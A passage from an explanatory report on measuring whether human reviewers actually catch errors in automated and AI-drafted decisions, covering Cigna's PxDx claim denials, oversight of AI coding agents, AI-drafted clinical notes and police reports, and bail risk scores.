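An auditor who finds quick approvals should ask the official about a few of them, preferably on the same day, before concluding that nobody reviewed the cases.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-documented case of very short reviews comes from American health insurance. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), a system at the insurer Cigna that checks whether a patient's diagnosis matches the treatment on the bill. If they don't match, a Cigna doctor signs off on a refusal to pay. According to internal documents, Cigna doctors refused more than 300,000 requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds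 to sign off on fifty.

The article does not explain how the average was calculated, and the average might leave out work done outside the system. The article also reports that one doctor refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which allows a rough check. If that doctor had worked on nothing else for eight hours every weekday, each claim would have had just under ten seconds.

Cigna's defence rests largely on the difference between comparing two codes, which ten seconds may be long enough to do, and reading a medical record, which takes longer. Cigna describes PxDx as simple code-matching for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and says that it automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks. No doctor had to see those claims, so the percentage doesn't show how carefully doctors reviewed the rest. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court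 filing, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that its doctors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

This is the exception for a decisive field, and it applies only if the codes show whether a treatment was necessary. The codes did not show this for one patient in ProPublica's report, whose doctor had ordered a $350 vitamin D test because of bone pain. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal. Cigna paid only after an independent doctor examined the patient's medical record and found the test necessary. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal after a PxDx review, so a small number of successful appeals would not show that the refusals were sound.

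Patients sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd found that three of the six named plaintiffs could not challenge the use of PxDx, because the system had not handled their claims. Cigna gave evidence that it sends a separate letter after every PxDx refusal and had sent none to these three, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary. People will struggle to dispute the quality of a review if they cannot find out which kind they received.

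The judge let part of the case continue. Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Courthouse News reported that the judge rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Because he was ruling on whether the complaint could proceed, he accepted its factual allegations as true and did not decide how long the doctors took.

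By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, Hoff reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). The 1.2-second figure is still an allegation in this lawsuit, and Cigna disputes it.

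### Whether longer reviews catch more errors

Review time above the minimum is much harder to interpret. In an experiment by Sterchi and colleagues, airport screeners took longer and found more prohibited items under a stricter rule for clearing bags, but they did not become measurably better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones.

Offices can plant errors to test whether officials catch more of them when they take longer. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* recommends regularly injecting anomalies where this harms nobody and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. Suppose a team reviews 400 planted errors of similar length and difficulty, and the office splits each official's cases at that official's median review time. If officials catch 75 percent of the errors in the slower half and 60 percent in the faster half, the 15-point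 gap is larger than its margin of error of about 9 points.

The gap still doesn't prove that more time would help. An official who notices an error will often stay on the case to confirm it and write a reason, so catching the error may lengthen the review. The office can reduce this problem by measuring time only until the official first opens the override form, but that time may still include confirming her suspicion.

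A better test is to vary how much time officials have. The office could give each official 30 cases on some randomly chosen days and 40 on others, with the same share of planted cases, and compare the results. The planted cases should also include correct outputs, because officials with more time might override more outputs whether or not they are wrong. If the catch rate rises on the lighter days and the false override rate does not, the extra time has improved the review.

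### Approving and interrupting an AI agent

AI agents take actions, such as editing files or running programs, and can ask for approval many times an hour. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervised Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users approve each action, but they can let the agent proceed without asking.

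| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and watch for problems instead. The company adds that these users may also be attempting harder tasks, which would need more human input however closely people watched.

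Interruptions can show that a user was paying attention, whereas review times can only show that a user was not. A user who interrupts was present and reacting, but one who doesn't may have followed every step and found no fault, or may have left the room.

Users also interrupt for reasons other than errors. In a sample of 500,000, they supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of interruptions. In another 17 percent the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in only about 3 percent of turns. The logs also don't show how many turns needed a correction, so a catch rate can't be calculated from them.

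Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites a 93 percent manual approval rate for the agent's requests, which is as ambiguous as any low override rate. To check whether reviewers had time to read each proposed change, an analyst would need its length and the time between the request and the click. This check is impossible for automatic approvals, which involve no click.

Anthropic also examined agents that other companies had built on its models. It found some human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures as upper limits. The figures also count any form of human involvement, even if nobody checked the action.

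A software engineer who ignores the individual steps may still catch mistakes at the end by running the program. An official who approved benefit decisions without reviewing them would usually have no equivalent test.

### How to analyse the logs

The EDPS checklist suggests measuring operators' average reaction time, but a reviewer can have a reasonable average while deciding many cases too quickly to have read them. Suppose Reviewers M and N each decide 100 cases that take at least one minute to read. M spends about four minutes on every case. N accepts 60 outputs after ten seconds each and spends nine minutes and 45 seconds on each of the other 40. Both average four minutes, but N's median is ten seconds and 60 percent of N's cases fall below the minimum. An office should therefore plot all the times and report the share below the minimum. The median is also less affected by files that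 people leave open, since one file left open during an hour-long lunch break adds 36 seconds to the average of 100 cases.

The share of quick acceptances can limit the catch rate. If N learned nothing about those 60 cases, wrong outputs should be as common among them as among the rest, and N would catch at most 40 percent of errors. A panel could test this for a team that works like N by re-examining 400 quick acceptances and 400 outputs chosen at random. If about 5 percent are wrong in both samples, the quick acceptances were no safer than other cases. If 1 percent of the quick acceptances and 5 percent of the random sample are wrong, officials were probably choosing safer cases, perhaps by the type of claim. In every 1,000 cases, only 6 of the 50 errors would then be among the 600 quick acceptances, so the limit would rise to 88 percent.

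Comparisons of review times between reviewers should cover one type of case at a time and adjust for file length, for example by using seconds per 100 words. They should also separate acceptances from overrides, because where only overrides require a written reason, overrides will take longer even if the reviewer reads both kinds of case equally carefully.

Logs can also show how reviewing changes over a shift. If the median time falls from four minutes in the first hour to ninety seconds in the last, officials may be tired, or may have saved the simple cases for the end. The software can rule out the second explanation by assigning cases in random order. Officials also get faster as they settle into similar work, so the office should check whether they catch fewer planted errors late in the shift. If they do, that would be a good reason to reduce the number of cases per shift, and the EDPS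 checklist already recommends a maximum.

### Surveillance of reviewers

A serious objection to logging every click and pause is that it puts staff under surveillance. Reviewers may reasonably fear that managers will use the data to demand speed. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. A later ProPublica investigation found that company dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, an insurer's approval of treatment in advance. Medical directors protested that they could not review the cases well in that time. If an organisation sets a minimum time instead, staff may simply wait until it has passed.

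The people affected by a decision have a strong interest in knowing whether anyone read their file. To find out, an office needs only the times at which officials opened documents and made decisions, not keystrokes, screenshots or webcam images. An audit team could keep the officials' names to itself, give managers only team totals and delete the detailed logs after a few months. Officials should be able to see and correct their own records, especially where they did the work outside the system. A short review time can have innocent explanations, so the office should look at the cases themselves before it questions anyone's performance.

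Privacy protection makes the analysis harder to check. Anthropic studied its users through a privacy-preserving tool, so its researchers could not manually check Claude's classifications against the underlying sessions. A benefits office could accept a similar limit for its routine statistics and let auditors open individual logs only when a case involves a planted error or an appeal.

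## Edits and remaining errors in AI-drafted documents

Interaction logs can show whether an official had time to read an AI-drafted letter, but not whether she corrected it. Language models now draft clinical notes, police reports and replies to patients, which a person then edits and signs. Classifying each review as an acceptance or an override is too coarse for this work, because a reviewer can send the draft unchanged, polish its wording, correct a fact or rewrite it entirely. She may also fix some errors in a document and leave others.

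### Edit rate, edit distance and retained-error rate

Three measures describe what happens to a draft:

- The edit rate is the share of drafts that reviewers change at all.
- The edit distance is how much of the text they change. A common version takes the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final text, and divides it by the length of the draft.
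- The retained-error rate is the share of the draft's errors that are still there when the reviewer signs.

Suppose a 200-word draft letter makes ten factual claims, two of them false, and three reviewers each edit a copy.

| | Reviewer S | Reviewer T | Reviewer U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words changed | 60 | 2 | 50 |
| Edit distance | 30% | 1% | 25% |
| False claims left in | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Retained-error rate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
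| New false claims added | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| False claims in the signed letter | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Reviewer S rewrote nearly a third of the letter to make it friendlier but left both false claims in. Reviewer T corrected one date and one sum of money. All three reviewers changed the draft, so they have the same edit rate, and S appears the most thorough by edit distance. Reviewer U's case shows why an office should also count new errors, which are equivalent to false overrides.

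Software can calculate the edit rate and edit distance by comparing two files, which helps explain their popularity. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that researchers commonly use edit distance and message length to study AI-drafted replies. But edit rate and edit distance only measure changes to the text, and retained errors are usually in text that the reviewer left alone. To find these errors, someone has to check the draft's claims against the case file or a recording.

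That person will miss some errors too. In *RadMatch* (2026), radiologists checking radiology reports with five to seven planted errors logged an average of 4.2 errors per reading. An office can estimate how many errors its auditors miss by having two of them check the same drafts independently. Suppose one finds 60 errors and the other finds 50, with 40 in common. The second auditor found two-thirds of the errors the first one found, so her 50 are probably about two-thirds of the total, which would be 75. Together they found 70, so they both missed about five. The true number is likely to be higher, because everyone tends to miss subtle errors. Reviewers probably leave those errors in as well, so the measured retained-error rate will tend to be too low.

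The retained-error rate also counts every error equally. The radiologists in *RadMatch* judged only 29 percent of the errors they logged to be clinically significant. If a draft has ten errors, three of them serious, and a reviewer fixes only the seven minor ones, the retained-error rate is 30 percent overall but 100 percent for serious errors. An office should report the two rates separately.

### Drafted replies to patients

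Biro and co-authors (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, measured retained errors directly, by planting them. They recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each doctor reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies, edited the drafts as they saw fit, and "sent" them to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

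- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors. On average, a doctor left about two-thirds of the faulty drafts uncorrected, and only one doctor caught all four. Between 35 and 45 percent of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited.

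These figures show that an edit rate can greatly overstate how many errors reviewers catch. At most 45 percent of doctors sent a given faulty draft untouched, so at least 55 percent edited it, but at most 35 percent corrected the error. For each faulty draft, therefore, at least one doctor in five made edits but left the error in. A clinic that counted every edited draft as a successful review would have put the catch rate on these drafts at 55 to 65 percent, when it was about a third.

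The doctors' opinions of the drafts were no better as a guide. In a survey after the exercise, 90 percent said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 percent considered the drafts safe to use.

Biro and co-authors suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. The experiment can't confirm this because it had no comparison group that saw a larger share of faulty drafts. It also had no group that wrote replies unaided, so some of the misses may reflect gaps in the doctors' knowledge, such as of current vaccination guidance. The average is also imprecise, because the experiment used only 20 doctors and four errors. Even if all 80 reviews of faulty drafts were independent, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, and a different four errors could have been much easier or harder to spot.

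### Clinical notes and radiology reports after review

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-assisted writing with unaided writing. Six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, then, after an hour's break, edited a language model's drafts for the same cases. The median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds.

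An audit of the 50 drafts found one invented statement, which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. The retained-error rate was therefore 17 percent, but with one error and six reviewers, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from under 1 to 64 percent. The audit also found six omissions, but the physicians had left out the same items in 21 of the 36 corresponding notes they wrote alone, so the missing details may not have been important. Song and colleagues did not check the omissions against the edited notes, so they have no retained-error rate for omissions.

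Three other physicians, who did not know how each note had been produced, rated the notes from 1 to 5.

| | Written alone | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |

Raters found the edited drafts more concise but slightly less complete and correct than the originals. The physicians may have cut useful details to save space. But the differences were small, and the raters agreed with each other only weakly on correctness.

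Song and colleagues also measured how much the wording of the edited notes overlapped with the drafts and with notes the same physicians had written alone. This comparison resembles the weight of advice, with the physician's own note as the first judgment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the edited notes scored 0.83 against the drafts and 0.69 against the physicians' own notes, so most physicians ended up closer to the draft. One physician scored 0.54 against the draft and 0.59 against their own note, and had evidently rewritten much of the text. These scores don't measure whether the draft or the physician had the facts right.

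Larger studies often compare only the finished documents. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) followed 11,980 readings in which radiologists worked from AI-drafted reports during normal care. Documentation was 15.5 percent more efficient, and other radiologists' ratings of accuracy did not change. This is good evidence that the drafts did not make reports worse overall. It doesn't show how many errors the radiologists removed, because they could have produced accurate reports either by carefully correcting poor drafts or by quickly approving good ones.

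A small study can also miss a real increase in errors. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) gave radiologists simulated AI drafts, some with deliberate errors, and found no significant difference in error rates from ordinary reporting. It compared about 30 reports of each kind. A study of that size would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in the share of faulty reports from 10 to 40 percent, and could easily miss a smaller increase.

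Asking reviewers to report errors themselves avoids the cost of a separate audit. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a system that drafts notes from recorded conversations, and physicians rated 356 of its 7,545 notes for errors. Such ratings help identify what the software gets wrong. But a doctor who rates a draft she is reviewing can report only the errors she notices, and she will normally fix those. Her count would therefore put her retained-error rate close to zero, however many errors she missed.

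Reviewers sometimes remove most errors. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent after people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. Speech recognition errors may be easier to spot than a language model's, because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people mistake a language model's polished style for reliability. *For the record* adds that omissions are particularly hard to catch, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

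### Substantive and stylistic edits

An office that can't check every claim can still track whether its reviewers' edits are substantive, meaning they change the document's meaning, or only stylistic. If nearly all the edits are stylistic, either the drafts contain few errors or reviewers are leaving them in. The office can find out which by checking a small random sample of drafts.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified the edits in 200 notes by 73 clinicians at a Californian health system. Their method had three main steps:

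1. Software aligned each draft with its final version and marked every inserted, deleted or replaced word, 1,804 changes in all.
2. The researchers grouped neighbouring changes with the sentences around them, which gave 713 edit units.
3. Eight coders labelled each unit with any of 11 codes that applied, such as medication, diagnosis or abbreviation.

Most edits concerned clinical content. Forty percent of the units involved tests, procedures or orders, 30 percent symptoms and 27 percent medication, while only 7 percent involved language and style. In one example, a clinician changed a dose of "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 milligrams. Many edits added details missing from the draft rather than correcting errors. Guo and colleagues selected notes that clinicians had edited, so the sample cannot show how often clinicians edit drafts. They also did not check whether the drafts or the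 final notes were correct.

The size of an edit is a poor measure of its importance. When a clinician changes "due to" to "likely due to", the edit distance is one word, but a firm diagnosis becomes tentative. Guo and colleagues coded such changes under language and style, although an auditor interested in errors should count them as substantive. Moving a 50-word paragraph to another heading can count as 50 deletions and 50 insertions, even though no facts change.

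Coders therefore need a rule based on an edit's effect on the reader. For example, they could call an edit substantive if it could change what a reader believes about the case or does next. The coder should know the subject and should not have made the edit. Checking the edit against the file can then establish whether it corrected an error, added something true or introduced a mistake. Asking the reviewer can help to explain an edit, since *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians also edit for legal and workflow reasons that aren't apparent from the text.

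Experts often disagree about what needs changing. The eight coders reached an average kappa of 0.57. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists corrected AI-generated reports, and at least two of them agreed on only 74 of 369 reports. The error count would have depended heavily on which radiologist did the review. In *RadMatch*, the researchers intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists graded as insignificant 71 percent of the invented findings they logged. An office that plants errors in drafts should have a separate panel rate their seriousness before it draws conclusions from the ones reviewers miss.

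Language models can do some of the classification. *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025) had GPT-4o compare trainees' drafts of breast-imaging reports with senior radiologists' final versions. For added or missing findings, agreement among human readers was 0.767 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, and it hardly changed when GPT-4o replaced one of the readers. Readers objected to some of GPT-4o's classifications, for example because a difference it flagged was only stylistic.

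Even a fairly accurate classifier can overcount substantive edits when they are rare. Suppose 200 of 1,000 edits are substantive, and the classifier recognises 90 percent of them but mislabels 10 percent of the 800 stylistic ones. It will report 180 + 80 = 260 substantive edits, which is 30 percent too many. If people check a random sample of the edits given each label, the office can estimate the two error rates and correct the total.

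### Police reports without a first draft

All of these measures require the original draft. Axon Enterprise sells American police forces a product called Draft One, which uses a language model to write a report from the audio of an officer's body camera. In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported, based on police records and Axon's manuals, that Draft One does not keep the draft after the officer closes the window. Before closing it, she edits the text, signs a statement that she has reviewed it, and copies it into the police force's records.

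The logs record that an officer requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what she changed. Some forces can't list the reports that the software helped to write. The police department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that such reports were not searchable. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it requires a disclosure in each report and could search for the product's name.

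An auditor can't calculate a retained-error rate without the draft. For example, an auditor might compare a final report with the video and find one false statement. If that was the draft's only error and the officer left it in, the rate is 100 percent. If the draft contained five errors and she corrected four, the rate is 20 percent. The draft may also have been accurate, and the officer may have added the false statement herself. The final report would be the same in each case. Running the software again on the same audio would not show which of these happened, because it might produce a different text.

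An Axon product manager said that the company does not store the AI draft "by design", to avoid creating "more disclosure headaches" for police forces and prosecutors. *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* reports Axon's statement that officers must edit, review and approve every report and remain responsible for its content, and that Draft One mirrors the established process, in which police forces save only the final report. EFF replies to this kind of argument that an officer with a word processor is the only author, whereas Draft One adds a second one. EFF's objection is stronger. When officers wrote their own reports, they had no machine's work to check. Axon's safeguard now depends on how well they check it, and deleting the draft removes the evidence needed to assess that.

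A police force could still test its officers by saving future drafts for an audit, or by giving them drafts with planted errors, as Biro and co-authors did with doctors. The software could also insert an error into some drafts and record whether the officer removes it. Removing an absurd sentence would show only that the officer skimmed the text. A plausible error, such as the wrong street name, would be a better test, provided the software kept it out of the official report.

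California's SB 524 requires police forces to keep the first AI-written draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*. They must also keep a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The governor signed the bill on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. While the bill was before the legislature, EFF wrote that Draft One, as then designed, could not comply with it.

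An auditor in California can therefore take a random sample of reports, compare each first draft with the footage to find its errors, and count how many remain in the final version. The auditor needs the footage because Draft One works only from sound, so a draft can match the conversation and still misdescribe what happened. The law doesn't require anyone to make this comparison, and it requires only the first draft to be kept. If an officer generates a second draft and edits it, an auditor who compares the first draft with the final report may credit the officer with corrections that the software made.

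### Fabricated citations in court filings

Some errors left in AI drafts have come to light in court without an audit. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2023 case in which lawyers filed a brief citing six court cases, not knowing that a language model had invented them. Citations are unusually easy for outsiders to check, because a judge or an opposing lawyer can look up the cases.

Each such discovery proves that a review failed, but the number of discoveries doesn't show how often reviews miss errors. Suppose outsiders find 50 invented citations in a year. If lawyers' drafts contained 100 and the lawyers removed half, the retained-error rate is 50 percent, and outsiders found every citation that remained. If the drafts contained 10,000 and the lawyers removed all but 500, the rate is 5 percent, and outsiders found a tenth of those that remained. Nobody outside the law firms knows how many invented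 citations lawyers removed before filing.

A rising count is equally hard to interpret. It could mean that lawyers have become careless, that more of them use language models, or that more judges look up the citations. A court could remove the last uncertainty by checking every citation in a random sample of filings each year. This would measure the share of filings that contain invented cases, but not the share of invented cases that lawyers catch before filing. Law firms would have to keep their drafts to measure that. They would also need to check whether each real case supports the argument, since a model can cite a real case for a point the court never decided.

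## Estimating how many of an algorithm's errors review prevents

An office that keeps every automated output and every final decision can see exactly what its reviewers changed. If it also knew the right answers, it could calculate what the review achieves:

errors prevented = wrong outputs corrected − correct outputs spoiled

Reviewer A corrected 200 errors and introduced 190 in the 10,000 cases, so review prevented a net 10 errors. A panel needs to re-examine only the 390 overrides to calculate this, because the outputs that A accepted would have stood without review. At ten minutes a file, that takes 65 hours. The net figure would vary by about 39 either way in another 10,000 cases, so the office could not be sure that A reduces errors overall. Appeals complicate the count because they would have caught some of the 200 errors anyway and will still catch some of the 190 new ones.

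The overrides can't show how many errors A missed. To calculate the catch rate, the office has to estimate how many errors remain among the 9,610 accepted outputs, and reading them all would take about 1,600 hours.

### Three estimates of the missed errors

The most direct method is to re-examine a random sample of the accepted outputs. Suppose a panel reads 400 and finds 12 wrong, or 3 percent. At that rate, reviewers missed about 288 errors among 9,610 accepted outputs. A corrected 200 errors, so the catch rate is 200/488, or 41 percent. The sample has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the number of missed errors could be from roughly 130 to 450, and the catch rate from 31 to 61 percent.

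Two professions already check samples of what a first screening ruled out. In lawsuits, lawyers who use software to find relevant documents often read a random sample of the ones it discarded, which they call an elusion test. American rules require laboratories that screen smear tests for cervical cancer to re-examine at least 10 percent of the slides their screeners called negative, including slides from high-risk patients as well as random ones. Including high-risk patients finds more missed cancers, but a laboratory that used the combined sample to estimate misses among all its negative slides would overestimate them unless it weighted the two groups.

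The estimate depends on the accuracy of the panel's judgments. A panel that misses subtle errors will count too few escapes and overstate A's catch rate, while one that marks correct outputs as wrong will understate it. Even a low rate of the second mistake matters, because A accepted 31 correct outputs for every wrong one. If the panel marked 1 percent of the 9,310 correct outputs as wrong, it would add 93 false errors to the 300 real ones, and A's catch rate would appear to be 34 percent.

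An office that already plants errors can estimate the total number of real errors without re-reading the accepted cases. Suppose A catches 40 of 100 planted errors. If A catches real errors at the same rate, the 200 real errors that A corrected are 40 percent of the total, so the total is 200/0.4, or 500. The 40 percent catch rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the total could be between about 400 and 660.

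If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones and A catches 60 of them, the office will estimate 333 real errors and conclude that 133 escaped, when 300 actually did. If they are harder to spot, the estimate will be too high.

An office can also compare what two re-examiners find, as with two auditors of AI-written drafts. Ecologists use the same method, capture–recapture, to count fish. Suppose two re-examiners independently check the same random 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs. One finds 60 errors and the other finds 50, with 30 in common, so the estimated total is

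60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together they found 80 errors, so about 20 were missed by both. That makes about 100 errors in 2,000 outputs, or 500 in 10,000, which again puts A's catch rate at 40 percent.

Neither re-examiner has to find every error, but the formula assumes that the errors one finds are no easier than average for the other to find. In practice, both tend to find the obvious ones. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors are obvious and 40 are subtle, and each re-examiner finds 80 percent of the obvious ones and 10 percent of the subtle ones. Each would find 52, with about 39 in common, and the formula would give a total of about 70 instead of 100. A's catch rate would then appear to be 57 percent. If the re-examiners specialise, for instance with one checking incomes and the other identities, the overlap will be too small and the total too high. Estimating the total separately for each type of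 error reduces both problems.

All three methods overstate the catch rate when there are errors that nearly everyone misses. An office can check one method against another. If it estimates 333 errors from planted cases and 500 from a random sample, the planted errors were probably too easy to catch.

### Who decides what counts as an error

Noise audits show that experts often disagree, and re-examiners do too. Suppose two panel members each read the 400 accepted outputs. Both call the same 8 wrong, and another 12 are wrong according to only one member. Counting only the 8 as errors implies 192 escaped errors and a catch rate of 51 percent, while counting all 20 implies about 480 escaped errors and a catch rate of 29 percent. The office should decide which outputs count as errors before anyone tallies the results. A third member could settle the 12 split cases, but the office should still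 report the range.

Re-examiners should not see the algorithm's output or the reviewer's decision. Suppose they do see the output, and defer to it so often that they recognise only half of the wrong outputs. A's measured catch rate would stay at about 40 percent, because the panel would miss half of the errors A corrected and half of those A let through. But the panel would credit A with correcting 100 errors instead of 200, and would count the other 100 as correct outputs that A spoiled, in addition to the 190 that A did spoil. Review would then appear to add 190 wrong decisions instead of preventing ten, and the algorithm would look more accurate than it is. The office can test for deference by hiding the output from the panel in a random half of the cases, or by planting wrong outputs in the panel's own sample.

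A panel of senior officials may also share the office's misunderstanding of a rule. If everyone in the office counts a payment as income when the law excludes it, none of the three methods will detect the mistake. An outsider on the panel, such as a lawyer who represents claimants, might notice it.

Two papers on automated checking give examples of wrong reference answers. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), language models checked answers for factual errors, and a flag counted as a false alarm if the answer had avoided the false claim that the researchers were trying to induce. People reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and found that 22 pointed to other real errors, two resulted from wrong labels and one was unclear. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes software that turned human feedback into reference labels and marked a contract as compliant by default if a certain piece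 of text was missing. One contract marked this way lacked mandatory tax clauses, and when an AI system correctly flagged the omission, the evaluation scored its answer as a false alarm.

The same can happen to a human reviewer, so a panel should re-read apparent false overrides before counting them. If 20 of A's 190 spoiled outputs turned out to be corrected errors, A would have prevented a net 50 wrong decisions (220 − 170), five times the original figure.

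### When the decision hides the outcome

A panel can't always re-examine a prediction, because a decision such as requiring cash bail can hide the outcome. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a judge overrides an algorithm 200 times. She releases 100 people for whom it recommended cash bail, and requires bail from 100 whom it would have released. If the police rearrest 25 of the people she released, then 75 of those overrides were right, judged by outcome. Nobody knows how many of the other 100 would have been rearrested after an unconditional release. If the number is x, the overrides prevented

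(75 − 25) + x − (100 − x) = 2x − 50

wrong decisions. Since x can be anything from 0 to 100, the judge may have added 50 wrong decisions or prevented 150.

Medicine has the same problem. If doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest because they expect no recovery, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) therefore evaluates predictions against the actual outcome where it is certain, and otherwise against experts' guesses. Those guesses may be the best evidence available, but the experts could share the pessimism of the doctors who withdrew life support.

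### Showing a risk score to judges at random

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score with a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the person without payment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests and shows how random assignment overcomes part of the selective labels problem. The figures below are hypothetical, with 1,000 cases in each group.

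| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released and rearrested | 140 | 130 |
| Released and not rearrested | 560 | 590 |
| Cash bail, so the outcome of release is unknown | 300 | 280 |

The top row shows ten fewer wrong releases with the score. Unnecessary bail can't be observed, but because assignment was random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge released 30 more of these people with the score, so she must have required bail from about 30 fewer. The score therefore prevented about 40 wrong decisions per 1,000, even though nobody knows the total number of wrong decisions in either group.

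This reasoning assumes that the score affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision, which would not hold if she told them about it. It also assumes that seeing the score in one case doesn't change her decisions in others. A judge who learns from the scores might apply what she learned to cases where she isn't shown one, which would hide some of the scores' effect. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes trials that randomise single decisions from those that randomise decision-makers or groups of them. Randomising judges would prevent this learning from affecting the comparison group, but a trial would need many more judges.

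In the trial, the judge agreed with the PSA about 5.6 percentage points more often when she saw it, but her rate of wrong decisions did not change significantly. The version published in September 2025 reports the same result.

That result concerns whether the algorithm helps the judge. Evaluating oversight requires knowing whether the judge improves on the algorithm, and the trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone. In the 948 cases where the judge had the PSA score, she overrode its recommendation 232 times. In 162 of those cases she released someone without bail when the PSA recommended bail, so the outcome is known. In the other 70 she required bail against the PSA's recommendation, so what would have happened without bail is unknown. Those 70 decisions are 7.4 percent of the total and could all have been right or all wrong, so the difference between the judge's and the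 algorithm's error rates could lie anywhere in a range of almost 15 percentage points. Details of each case and data from the group without the score can narrow that range.

Even with this uncertainty, the analysis found that the PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did. When the outcome was new violent crime, the PSA's overall error rate was also significantly higher. By this measure, the judge's review prevented more wrong decisions than it caused.

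But this is weak evidence that she could recognise the algorithm's errors. She required bail in 26 percent of the cases with the score, while the PSA recommended it in 35 percent. Only 5 percent of all those arrested went on to commit a new violent crime, so almost every decision to require bail counts as an error. A judge who ignored the files and released some people at random against the PSA's advice would probably have beaten it too. In signal detection terms, the judge may have had a better criterion but no better sensitivity. The trial also can't identify deference in an individual case because, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* notes, when a judge agrees with the PSA, nobody knows what she would have decided without it.

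*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar trial with 9,855 cases in Utah, where missing outcomes are a much larger problem. The judges there were harsher than the PSA. When they saw its recommendation, they required bail against its advice in 46 percent of all cases, so assuming the best and the worst for every missing outcome would be almost useless.

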